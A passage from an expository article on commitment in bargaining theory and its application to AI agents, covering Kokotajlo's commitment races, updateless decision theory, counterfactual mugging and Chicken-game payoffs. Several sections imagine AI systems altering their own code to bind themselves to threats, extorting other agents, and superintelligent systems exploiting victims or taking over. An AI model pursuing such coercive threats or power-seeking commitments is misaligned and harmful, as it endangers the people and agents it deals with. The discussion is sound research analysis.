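The effect gets stronger as stubbornness becomes rarer. If each player has a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn, the slower player gives way to the $5 demand at once about 94% of the time. As that chance approaches zero, she becomes certain to give way at once, and the delay disappears. If the players also have enough stubborn types to imitate, their shares in this limit are inversely proportional to their discount rates. Two equally patient players get half each, and one who discounts the future twice as fast as the other gets a third.

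Abreu and Gul stress that who makes offers, and when, hardly matters in this contest. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, where players alternate offers and neither can be stubborn, the division can depend on which player takes a few seconds longer to reply. In Abreu and Gul's model, once both players have announced their demands, any procedure that lets both make frequent offers leads to the same result, though the order in which they announce their demands can still matter.

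### Which results depend on the means of commitment

Small changes in how commitments work can reverse these conclusions. According to work cited by Chlaß and Miettinen, if commitments are free, permanent and certain to succeed, any equilibrium of the original bargaining game remains possible. If players can withdraw commitments at a cost that everyone knows, they usually agree without waste, and commitment affects only who gets what. According to Dutta, a 2010 paper by Li found that the waste in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model may also depend on whether players choose their demand and decide whether to attempt commitment in one step or two.

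The argument that both sides must try relies on their attempts failing independently. In the $10 example, he gains from trying only when her attempt fails and his succeeds. That could never happen if both attempts depended on the same event, such as whether a court would enforce such contracts. He would then do better to save the fee and wait whenever he expected her to try, and the lopsided agreements would be possible again. Independence seems reasonable for two politicians who answer to different electorates, but less so for two firms that sign similar contracts under the same law.

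The effect of a tiny chance of being committed also depends on where that chance comes from. In Tatur's model, a player whose attempts to commit succeed more often than the other's keeps the larger share even as both chances of success shrink in proportion. In Abreu and Gul's model, a player who is more likely to be stubborn loses that advantage as both chances shrink in this way, and patience determines the division. Tatur's players have only one round, while Abreu and Gul's have time to build a reputation for stubbornness from almost nothing.

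Abreu and Gul's result also depends on stubborn players never accepting less than they demand. A referee suggested a type of player who demands some share but would secretly accept anything above 80% of it. If a player demanded $6, his opponent might offer a little over $4.80 to find out whether he was this type. A stubborn player would accept, while a rational one might refuse and hope for more. A player could then reveal that he is rational without giving in, so the details of the bargaining procedure can matter again.

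With more than two parties, the voting rule also matters. Miettinen and Vanberg study groups in which each member can try to bind itself to reject any proposal that gives it less than some minimum. An attempt may fail because its justification collapses. For example, a country might base its position in climate talks on its emissions per head, only for new measurements to show that they are much higher than it had claimed. If all members must agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the group grows. Efficient equilibria exist only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to hold. If all members but one must agree, every equilibrium is efficient, because a member who demands too much can expect the others to leave it out.

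## Racing to commit before learning about the other side

A commitment has no effect on a bargainer who never hears of it, as Schelling noticed in the case of someone who can't be reached. So a bargainer may do better by staying ignorant of what the other side has done and committing before she can find out. In the economic models above, the rules of the game fix what each player can see. Writers on AI systems have asked what happens if agents decide for themselves how much to learn before they commit.

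### How the better predictor can lose

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an AI agent play the demand game for $10, each writing down a whole number from 0 to 10. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, so it knows her number before it writes its own.

The human can't simulate the agent and has only heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. She writes 9 and gets $9. Writing 10 would be riskier, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.

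Two such agents could presumably settle on $5 each, yet one of them gets only $1 when it faces a human who understands far less than it does. Soares and Fallenstein say that her inability to predict the agent seems to give her an "epistemic high ground", and they find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. The agent in their example adapts to her number even though it follows an updateless theory, because it works out that number while it is choosing and treats the result as given.

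The human wrote 9 only because she expected the agent to adapt to her demand. If she had expected it to write 5 whatever she did, she would have written 5. She has therefore exploited the agent's readiness to adapt. An agent facing a rock with a 9 painted on it also can't do better than $1, but the rock isn't exploiting the agent, because its number doesn't depend on how it expects the agent to respond.

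Dai worries that an AI system working out decision theory for itself might make this kind of mistake by simulating another agent for too long, which would give the other agent a reason to commit to accepting only a deal that favours itself. Suppose one program simulates another step by step, and the second commits to a demand at step 1,000. If the first always runs the simulation to the end, the second can rely on it to find the demand and give in. But the second gains nothing from making the demand extreme if the first always stops at step 500, because the first never reaches the demand.

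### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo generalises this worry. He argues that some agents have a reason to commit as early as possible, and may commit so early that everyone ends up worse off.

The argument is about consequentialists in a narrow sense, meaning agents that choose entirely by the consequences they expect and don't care how they came to face their options. Someone who would refuse to pay a blackmailer on principle, even at a net loss, is not a consequentialist in this sense.

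Kokotajlo's first premise is that such agents are bullies. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they adapt to the incentives others set up and so give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example of both tendencies. A researcher has written a computer virus that would cost him and a wealthy trading agent at least $150 million each. Once he has released it, the agent can stop it only by wiring him $100 million within a day. He hates risk, so he will release the virus only if he is confident the agent will pay. After the release, paying is at least $50 million cheaper than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would not have released it against an agent he expected to refuse.

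If agents behave like this, whoever commits first has a great advantage. The researcher gains if he commits to his threat before the agent commits to refusing, and the agent is safe if it commits first. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Kokotajlo thinks the advantage can survive even when the same parties meet repeatedly and care about their reputations. He points to the folk theorem, a game theory result that patient players who keep meeting can sustain a very wide range of outcomes as equilibria. Many of these outcomes are lopsided, and a player who commits first may be able to pick the one that suits him.

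Kokotajlo's "first" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline and gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. In Slepnev's game, the agent could write its 1 on Monday and the human could write her 9 on Tuesday, and she would still have moved first, because its number depends on hers and not the other way around. A bargainer who commits in January gains nothing against someone who commits in March without having heard about it. An agent can also learn about others by thinking about what they would probably do, so it can lose the first move by thinking too long.

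So each agent has a reason to commit while it still knows little. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or taking a growing pot of money. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would rather take the pot just before the other does. Similarly, agents would all benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each does better by committing earlier. He claims that this race will make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He doesn't claim that they will commit at once, since they also have ordinary reasons to think before doing anything drastic.

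Two agents that commit before learning about each other may make commitments that can't both succeed, like two drivers in a game of chicken who both throw out their steering wheels.

Kokotajlo thinks that AI systems would be especially prone to racing to commit. They could bind themselves by altering their own code, and others who could read the code would believe them. If others can also follow an agent's reasoning as it happens, the agent can't bluff and faces constant pressure to commit before thinking further. Becoming updateless would be like making many commitments at once.

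He tells two stories to show how bad early commitments can be. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He also resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and a few years later he was glad that he hadn't been able to commit to anything.

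Kokotajlo described these as strong claims that he held weakly, and he wasn't certain that the problem was big. By September 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, conflict is unavoidable only when attempts to commit can fail. Kokotajlo argues that even perfectly reliable commitments can conflict, because a player who waits to see what the other has done gives up the advantage of committing first.

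### When committing blind pays

In the Chicken game from the first section, each driver gets 3 if both yield and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. A driver who can't see the other's choice does better to commit to daring when the other is more than 50% likely to yield. If both drivers reason this way and know the odds, the only equilibrium in which they use the same strategy is one where each commits to daring with probability one half. They then crash in a quarter of their meetings and average 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both always yielded.

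Suppose he can secretly look at her choice before making his own. He dares when she yields and yields when she dares, so he averages 2.5, half a point more than he would without looking. But if she finds out that he looks, she will dare every time and he will get 1, which is a point less than he would get without looking.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni says that two agents that avoid learning each other's demands are playing this game, and that nothing guarantees they start with the same beliefs. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will yield, each expects 2.4 from daring and 2.2 from yielding, so both dare and they crash. If each puts the chance at 40%, both yield and get 3, more than either expected.

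A worse crash makes blind commitment rarer. If each driver loses c points in a crash, daring is better only when p, the probability that the other driver yields, is above (1 + c)/(2 + c). With c = 8, this threshold is 90%. In the equilibrium, each driver dares one time in ten, they crash in one meeting in a hundred, and each averages 2.8 points. So if agents estimate each other's behaviour correctly, terrible conflicts do less damage on average than mild ones, because fear of them keeps most agents from gambling. But if both drivers mistakenly think the other is 95% likely to yield, both dare and lose 8 points.

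An agent that minds conflict less will risk it more often. If a crash is worth 0.5 to one driver instead of 0, he gains by daring whenever p is above one third. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be unusual among AI systems, since a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand. But he doesn't think we can rule out systems whose values or beliefs make aggressive demands attractive.

DiGiovanni says that people often doubt that very intelligent agents would fight, because some deal would have left them all better off. Two sides could, for example, agree to divide the prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning the fight. He answers that this deal would leave neither side worse off than fighting, but so would many others. If both sides would lose enough by fighting, even a deal that gives one side almost everything leaves both better off. Each side therefore has a reason to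 commit to the deal it prefers and hope that the other hasn't committed already. Committing may have been each side's best choice given what it knew at the time, even if it led to a fight that was a mistake in hindsight.

### What a race uses up

Economists call a race to act first a preemption game. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that when two firms race to adopt a new technology, the threat of being overtaken leaves the first adopter with no more profit than the second.

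*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) uses a similar model. Each firm can see when another invests, and no firm can undo an investment. Waiting makes the investment cheaper, but a firm that invests early has the market to itself for a while.

Suppose that the market lasts ten years and that we can ignore interest. A firm earns $4 million a year while it is the only investor, and $2 million a year once both have invested. The cost of investing falls from $18 million in year 4 to $8 million in year 6 and $2 million in year 8 (in general it is half of (10 − t)² million dollars in year t). The second firm does best to invest in year 8. It then earns $4 million in the two years that remain, and makes a profit of $2 million. The first firm's profit depends on when it invests:

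| First firm invests in | Cost | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | $8 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Year 5 | $12.5 million | $3.5 million | $2 million |
| Year 4 | $18 million | $2 million | $2 million |

A firm guaranteed to go first would invest in year 6 and make twice as much as its rival. Without that guarantee, the rival would rather invest just before year 6 to get ahead, the first firm would then rather invest before that, and so on back to year 4, when going first is worth no more than going second. The race costs the first firm $2 million without benefiting the second.

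The earlier an agent commits in a race, the less it has thought about its commitment. If the comparison with the firms holds, each agent will move its commitment earlier until the mistakes it expects to make are as bad for it as coming second. A rule against investing before year 6 would save the firms $2 million in total, and mandatory delays might help bargainers for the same reason.

The economic results also suggest that a race is not inevitable. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if there is little to gain from going first, both firms adopting late is an equilibrium, and it is the best outcome in which they are treated alike. According to Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, Mills showed in 1988 that the race uses up the profits only if firms can make credible threats for free. If threats are costly, for example because firms must invest in separate steps, the first firm can keep almost as much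 profit as a monopolist would.

The result for two firms doesn't carry over to more than two. With three, the race for second place may be so intense that the second investment comes very early. A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to invest even earlier, which may not be worth the cost. If it isn't, the first two firms invest together.

However, the model excludes the case that worries Kokotajlo most, where two sides commit at the same instant and each later wishes it had waited. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler assume that if several firms try to invest simultaneously, only one of them, chosen at random, succeeds. The others see this and can reconsider, which agents that commit without seeing each other cannot do.

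### When both sides only want to be fair

Commitments can lead to conflict even when neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than you would get under the Nash solution, a standard rule for dividing gains. The other uses a different standard rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war.

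The two rules differ, for example, when A and B are dividing $10, B can receive at most $5, and neither gets anything if they disagree. Their shares, a and b, then satisfy a + b ≤ 10 and b ≤ 5.

With equal bargaining strength, the Nash solution maximises a × b. The product is largest when each gets $5.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. It is different from the Kalai solution, which Dutta's players approach. A could get at most $10 and B at most $5, so A's share must be twice B's. A therefore gets $6.67 and B gets $3.33, two thirds of their maximums.

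Both sides have a reasonable case. B can say that they would have split the money evenly without the cap, and that the cap only rules out deals in which B gets more than half, which nobody was proposing. A can say that an even split gives B the most it could get under the cap, but gives A only half of what it could get.

If each side adopts the rule that favours it, A demands $6.67 and B demands $5, for a total of $11.67, which is more than the $10 available. Each thinks the other is asking for $1.67 too much. If both have bound themselves never to give in to bullies, they lose the whole $10 over that difference. The reverse mismatch, with A following the Nash rule and B following the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, would do much less harm because their demands would total only $8.33.

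Kokotajlo says that an agent has the same incentive to commit early whether it wants to exploit others or avoid being exploited. In both cases, it wants the others to adapt their decisions to its own. This makes it harder to prevent races by building AI systems that only defend themselves.

If A had never heard of the Nash rule, more thought might have led it to leave room for that rule in its commitment. DiGiovanni accepts that careful updateless agents could avoid such blunders. But A may know both rules and still prefer not to find out which one B uses, because if B knew that A would find out, B could get its way by committing to $5.

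### Would reputation prevent it?

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, partly because giving in to one bully attracts others, so people have a reason to resist. Kokotajlo agrees that reputation usually protects people, and that it would usually protect consequentialists too. A consequentialist won't give in to a threat if it expects that doing so will invite more threats.

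He gives several reasons why this might work less well for AI systems. People can't easily bind themselves to lifelong revenge, but an AI system might do so by changing its code. Some AI systems may be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against. A threat might also be so severe that avoiding it matters more than any effect on later dealings, or the victim might not believe that other powerful agents are around to exploit its weakness. People do carry out brutal threats, especially where there is no government, and he wants AI systems to be safer than that.

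In a later discussion, Kokotajlo was more hopeful, though he still considered the risk unacceptably high. He pointed out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He thought that if AI systems took over the world and were only as competent at this as people are, they would most likely squabble, perhaps fight here and there, and eventually set up norms and a stable government.

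A critic replied that exploitation among superintelligent systems could be much worse than among people. Human exploiters need their victims alive to work for them and can't make them so unhappy that they rebel. A superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to the exploiter and let that system take over.

The kidnapping example covers what happens once someone can enforce rules. It seems to apply little to the earlier period, when the first powerful systems may be making their commitments. Reputation can also help a bully. In Abreu and Gul's model, a player gains by building a reputation for never backing down.

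### Agents that have learned to resist

In later replies, Kokotajlo puts more weight on the fact that few real agents are consequentialists in his sense. Evolution, culture and experience have given people defences against exploitation, including a sense of fairness and a dislike of giving in. An AI system might acquire similar defences in training. Agents that understand commitment races also have a reason to stop being consequentialists, since others can pressure a consequentialist into making concessions.

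He suggests a defence in which the agent maximises expected utility as usual, but also checks every plan it considers for signs of exploitation and rejects any that looks too much like it. A clever opponent might find a form of exploitation that the check doesn't recognise, particularly if it could run a copy of the agent and try thousands of offers. If the agent knew about the copy, it could treat any deal found this way as exploitation. A clumsy check might also make the agent turn down good deals.

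Bullying is not worthwhile if enough agents resist. Suppose an agent can get 3 from everyone by compromising, or can dare and get 4 from those who give way and 0 from those who resist. Daring is better only if more than three quarters of the others give way, so it is deterred if a quarter of them resist. Kokotajlo adds that the others might even join forces against a known bully.

But a bully that has already committed can't be deterred, and resisting it leaves the victim with 0 instead of 1. The victim gets 3 instead of 1 from each would-be bully it deters. With these payoffs, resistance is worthwhile if it deters more than one bully in three. Kokotajlo concedes that making oneself impossible to exploit may not be worthwhile if enough agents have already bound themselves to punish anyone who doesn't surrender.

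DiGiovanni thinks this does not resolve the main difficulty. A resister hopes others will see its commitment and moderate their demands, but a bully can just as reasonably hope others will see its commitment and give way. Each refuses to let its policy depend on the other's, so neither can be confident that the other will adapt. Kokotajlo suspects that various asymmetries favour fair and cooperative agents, but he is far from confident that they are strong enough to eliminate the problem.

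### Postponing the dangerous thoughts

An agent that commits too soon may commit to something foolish, but if it thinks for too long, it may learn enough about other agents for them to exploit it. Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could avoid both problems by choosing what to think about. It would keep learning about the world and about bargaining in general, but put off thinking in detail about what particular adversaries might demand. After finding and adopting a bargaining strategy with good properties, it could safely learn about those adversaries.

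This would reduce the pressure to commit quickly, especially if most agents did the same before they had learned much about one another. It wouldn't ensure that their strategies were compatible. A and B could both have studied bargaining for years without studying each other, and still make demands that add up to $11.67 when there is only $10 to divide.

People could also leave the problem to more capable AI systems, which might be much better at game theory. DiGiovanni agrees that some of it can wait, but less than one might hope. An AI system can be powerful enough to enter a high-stakes bargain before it is especially good at bargaining. Skill at other problems may not help much, since commitment races are subtle and unlike most problems a system will have faced. Better technology can help agents coordinate when they all want the same outcome, but it doesn't determine how they should divide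 the gains when each wants a different division. Developers might also build poor commitments into early systems, and it could take time to establish ways to make good commitments credible.

### Is there really any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argues that agents are under no serious time pressure. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) On this view, an agent faces only two deadlines. It must commit before it simulates the other side to learn its commitment, and before it has used so much computing power on its decision that others can no longer simulate it. It can put off simulating the other side for as long as it likes, so it has plenty of time to think.

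Both sides would then commit without looking, as in Chicken, but the essay argues that they can do better than drive straight or swerve. Each can choose a demand close to half and make its punishment proportional to the overlap. Suppose that each commits to 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If x is the percentage each ends up with:

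x = 49 − ½ × (51 − x), so x = 47

They lose 6% of the pie between them instead of all of it. The second round of punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, someone could demand 70%, hoping to meet a pushover, and still get 49% if the other side had demanded 51%. The second round, under the same formula, leaves the greedy side with 28% and the other with 9%.

The scheme works well only if the demands are nearly compatible. Two sides that each demand 55% keep 35% each. If A and B in the fairness example used it with their demands of $6.67 and $5, A would get $3.33 and B $1.67. They would lose half of the money, which is still better than losing all of it. The essay assumes that superintelligent agents would guess each other's demands quite accurately, which may be true if they all regard an even split as the obvious choice.

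On 13 April its author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The doubt was that an agent might imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it without meaning to. By 16 April the author had found a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent makes an exception to its commitment and gives way to anyone who became immovable before realising it would do so. The exception helps the agent whenever it meets such an opponent, and it doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become immovable, because it excludes everyone who did so in order to benefit from it. But if agents make this exception, the winner is whoever binds itself to a high demand while knowing the least, and the race may begin again. The author continued to defend the scheme only as a way to keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

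A commenter suggested that refusing could still work, because it punishes whoever decided to become immovable. If such refusals were common, fewer agents would make that decision. The essay's author found this plausible, since even a simple agent might be able to imagine parts of how a more complex one reasons. But a commitment race encourages agents to bind themselves before they have thought about how others will respond, and refusals don't deter agents that do this.

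## Following a plan chosen before learning

An agent in a commitment race hurries partly because it fears learning something about its rival that will make it give way. Some people reply that an updateless agent has nothing to fear, because it can think for as long as it likes, find out what the rival demands, and still do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that this solves only part of the problem.

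### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the usual test case for updateless agents in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor that is always right and honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a woman for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid on tails. She first hears of the game when Omega tells her the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

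If she pays, she loses $100 for nothing, so she would refuse under both CDT and EDT. But before the toss, a plan to pay was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse was worth nothing. Had she known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused. An updateless agent pays without a contract because she compares whole plans using the probabilities she had before learning how the coin fell. Soares and Fallenstein call this approach policy selection.

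A symmetric version of the game avoids the common objection that it is absurd to pay for a prize already out of reach. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who would pay either way is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who refuses is certain to get nothing.

Even so, the best plan depends on what the agent believed at the start. A commenter on Nesov's essay imagined a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose that, before meeting either predictor, the agent assigns probability p to meeting the second one and 1 − p to meeting Omega. A plan to pay Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a plan to refuse is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about one third.

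### The same reasoning in Chicken

In Chicken, seeing the other driver dare is like hearing that the coin landed tails. Yielding is now the better act, but a plan to yield may be the reason she dared. Suppose that she moves first and he sees her move, but that she can predict his plan and will make her best response to it. With the payoffs from the first section, his plan leads to these results:

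| His plan | Her best response | He gets | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield if she dares, dare if she yields | Dare | 1 | 4 |
| Do whatever she does | Yield | 3 | 3 |
| Dare whatever she does | Yield | 4 | 1 |

A CDT agent follows the first plan because it makes the best response to whatever it sees. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) can follow either of the others. Abram Demski writes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that such an agent can be a bully or can refuse to respond to bullies. The updateless agent doesn't need to commit before the other player moves, and watching her move doesn't harm it.

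### Ignoring the results of one's own reasoning

In Slepnev's game, however, the AI agent followed an updateless theory and still got only $1 of the $10, because it adapted to a number it had worked out rather than observed. To avoid this, an agent would also have to be updateless about the results of its own reasoning, a property researchers call logical updatelessness.

Counterfactual mugging shows the difference if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. Omega must pick the digit without knowing the answer. Before calculating it, an agent might give each answer a 50% chance, so a plan to pay looks as good as it did with the coin. If the agent then works out that the answer is the one for which Omega asks for $100, it knows that it could never have won. An agent that is updateless only about observations keeps its $100.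 A logically updateless agent pays, because it still gives weight to a world that it has proved impossible.

It is hard to say why an agent should follow such a plan. In *Disentangling Four Motivations for Acting in Accordance with UDT* (2023), Julian Stastny considers what could persuade someone who isn't already updateless to act as if she were. She might have committed herself earlier, she might care about what happens in worlds where the coin fell differently, or she might suspect that she is in Omega's simulation. Stastny thinks even all these reasons together probably wouldn't lead her to ignore logical facts she knew from the start. She could also adopt an updateless theory because she had rejected all the others, but she would still have to decide which beliefs to start from and how much of her reasoning to ignore.

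Nobody has a satisfactory way to build a logically updateless agent either. Dai writes in *UDT Shows That Decision Theory Is More Puzzling Than Ever* that it isn't clear how to make even the most obvious version work. Demski points out that thinking for longer is a kind of updating. But an agent that fixes its plan after very little thought may be relying on poor beliefs, because the best current theory of uncertainty about mathematics guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed quickly. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), he asked whether there was a principled way for an agent to think long enough to avoid such poor beliefs without learning things it would need to ignore.

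A commenter on Demski's later essay argued that thinking more can't make an updateless agent exploitable. The agent could yield to a driver who had always been reckless but crash into one who had become reckless to exploit it, so nobody would gain by becoming reckless. The commenter then wrote a formal rule under which the agent yields unless it can prove that its opponent will. Dai replied that he would drive straight at such an agent, which would simulate him, find that he wasn't going to yield, and yield itself. The commenter agreed that it would yield. Dai added that an agent that thinks for longer could also miss chances to cooperate, because it could become too hard for others to predict.

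### The trade-off between learning and bargaining power

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argues that a better theory won't remove the difficulty. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond better to what it learns, but anyone who can predict its response may use that against it. If the agent ignores the information, it can't be manipulated through it, but it may end up in conflict with someone who was never going to yield.

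Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can manipulate it. Otherwise, the agent has decided in advance to ignore some of the information, and it may have decided badly.

The better plan depends on whom the agent expects to meet. Suppose that a fraction r of other drivers predict his plan and adapt to it, and that the rest dare whatever he plans. If he plans to yield to anyone who dares, they all dare and he gets 1. If he plans to dare regardless, he gets 4 from those who adapt and 0 from the rest, an average of 4r. Daring is therefore better if he thinks that more than a quarter of drivers will adapt. An agent who expects 20% to adapt will plan to yield, and one who expects 50% to adapt will plan to dare. Both must choose before finding out who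 is right, because others could exploit a plan that depends on what the agent learns.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent that is afraid to learn didn't seem updateless to him. In his view, learning just means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent needs to stay ignorant of something only if someone would punish it specifically for having learned it. That person would normally lose by doing so.

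Soto agreed, and said his argument didn't assume otherwise. He had sometimes described the agent as scared of information to make the idea easier to follow. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and its plan can use what it learns. It still has to decide in advance which actions will depend on which information, and no rule settles this for every set of starting beliefs. Agents with different beliefs may choose plans that clash.

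Yudkowsky's reply answers the fear of seeing the other side's demand, which drives part of the race, because an agent that trusts itself to keep to its plan can look at the demand. But the reply doesn't show that two such agents will choose compatible plans, and Soto said he had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would.

Soto thinks bargaining may not get easier as agents become more intelligent, although people often assume that systems much more intelligent than we are will find a way to coordinate. He thinks it is a good rule of thumb to expect such systems to succeed at tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but beating a copy of oneself at Go doesn't get easier as one improves. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate and also better ways to get a little more for themselves. Coordination might still improve faster than trickery,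 but that would need a separate argument.

### When both sides are updateless

DiGiovanni similarly argues that two updateless agents will each refuse to let their demand depend on the other's, because that dependence would reduce their bargaining power. They are then back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves, even if each can see exactly what the other is doing.

Suppose each agent starts out believing there is a 60% chance that the other will yield. Daring then looks better than yielding (2.4 against 2.2), as it did for the blind drivers in the previous section, so both plan to dare. Unlike those drivers, these two can watch each other all the way to the collision. By then each knows that yielding would get it 1 instead of 0. But both still follow the plan that looked best at the start, which was to dare whatever they saw, so both get 0.

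Demski compares this to a group of people who try to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Agents that follow other theories may also have to move simultaneously, but they can use past experience to predict each other. When two updateless agents meet, each wants to decide how it will react to the other before the other has decided anything. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A plan that covers every contingency is also harder to choose well than a single act, and the race leaves the agents less time to choose it.

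The woman who pays Omega doesn't face this difficulty because she is coordinating with herself in another possible world, and both versions of her start from the same beliefs. Two separate agents have no reason to share starting beliefs, and an agent that ignores everything it has learned can't tell what the other's starting beliefs were.

It is also unclear whether competition would favour updateless agents. Soto notes that an agent that always dares is betting on its starting beliefs, and does very well if others give way but very badly if they don't. An agent that chooses its best response to what it sees will always avoid the crash, so it may survive longer, but it may also lose most of its resources to bullies.

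### Threateners can ignore policies too

A policy of refusing threats doesn't necessarily prevent them, though people sometimes hope it will because nobody gains by threatening someone who won't give in. The threatener can ignore the target's policy, just as a bully can ignore a resister's. DiGiovanni writes that the argument that one side should adapt to the other's commitment "can just be turned on its head".

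The computer virus example from the previous section shows how both could go wrong. Suppose that releasing the virus costs the researcher and the trading agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and that he is no longer averse to risk. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that he will release the virus regardless of its policy, and a 50% chance that he will release it only if the agent plans to pay. If the agent plans to refuse, it loses $75 million on average. If it plans to pay, he will release the virus in both cases, and the agent loses $100 million. The agent therefore plans to refuse.

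The researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent will refuse to pay no matter what he does. If he releases the virus regardless of the agent's policy, he gains $100 million 70% of the time and loses $150 million 30% of the time, an average gain of $25 million. So he releases it. The agent refuses to pay, and both lose $150 million, although each chose the better plan given their beliefs.

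With these figures, the agent should refuse as long as the chance that the threatener ignores its policy is below two thirds, while the threatener should go ahead only if the chance that the agent ignores his policy is below 40%. Refusing therefore remains the better plan even if the agent is wrong about its opponent more often than the threatener can be. This should make such threats rarer, but it doesn't rule them out.

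### Revising the plan when new possibilities come to mind

An agent that fixed its plan early may have overlooked some possibilities. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that when the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should work out what it ought to have believed at the start if it had thought of that possibility then. It should switch to the plan that would have looked best given those beliefs, as far as its past actions allow. They contrast this with a closed-minded agent, which keeps to its original plan.

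Their example is a game of Chicken in which a driver, Alice, faces a predictor who moves first. Alice loses nothing if she dares and the predictor yields, 1 point if she yields and the predictor dares, and 10 points if both dare and crash. She has only thought of predictors who adapt to her plan, so she plans to dare whatever happens and expects the predictor to yield. The predictor dares instead, and she then realizes that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare whatever her plan is.

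Let c be the probability that she should have assigned to this at the start. If she plans to dare regardless, she loses 10c points on average. If she plans to yield when the predictor dares, she loses 1 point every time, because the ordinary kind of predictor will foresee her yielding and dare too. An open-minded Alice therefore yields if c is above one tenth.

But an ordinary predictor can exploit this by daring, since he knows that this will make Alice think of crazy predictors and yield. Macé and colleagues describe another version of open-mindedness, which keeps to the old plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent in this way. The ordinary predictor then yields, but Alice crashes into every crazy one. If c is 20%, she loses 2 points on average instead of 1. They show that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and optimal by its revised beliefs, and they prefer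 the version that sometimes lets others exploit the agent.

This seems the right choice if Alice can trust her estimate of c. But she has to make that estimate after seeing the predictor dare, without letting what she saw affect it. Treating the two kinds of predictor as equally likely gives 50%, but thinking about how such predictors might have evolved could give a very different figure. Macé and colleagues leave open which principles an agent should use. They also note that others may find a closed-minded agent easier to simulate, which would make its plan a more effective commitment, so an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded.

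As DiGiovanni accepts, open-mindedness could prevent blunders like the war over two fairness rules in the previous section, but it doesn't help two agents that have thought of everything relevant and still expect each other to yield.

### Ignoring observations but not reasoning

Another compromise is to be updateless about observations while making full use of new reasoning. Such an agent pays in the original counterfactual mugging but not in the version with pi. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it is under less pressure to commit while it knows little. Demski also thinks it is still worth being updateless about observations, but being updateless about reasoning doesn't seem to him to make sense. He is uncomfortable treating the two so differently because he doubts there is a clean division between them.

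The compromise leaves the agent open to the trick in Slepnev's game. Supporters of the compromise accept some such losses, and suggest that the agent could commit itself by other means where it expects to be tricked. Soto objects that the agent would have to choose those commitments before it had thought much about them. He also doubts that every other agent would give up the chance to exploit an agent that adapts to its own conclusions.

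Demski suggests that agents might instead learn from experience when to behave as an updateless agent would, without fixing their beliefs at the start. He thinks people's starting assumptions match fairly well in practice because everyone has spent a long time learning about the same world. So agents that learned more before setting their plans might be more likely to choose compatible ones. But they would also have more time to learn what their rivals would do, and a rival that had settled its demand earlier could exploit that knowledge.

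## Refusing unfair offers with a set probability

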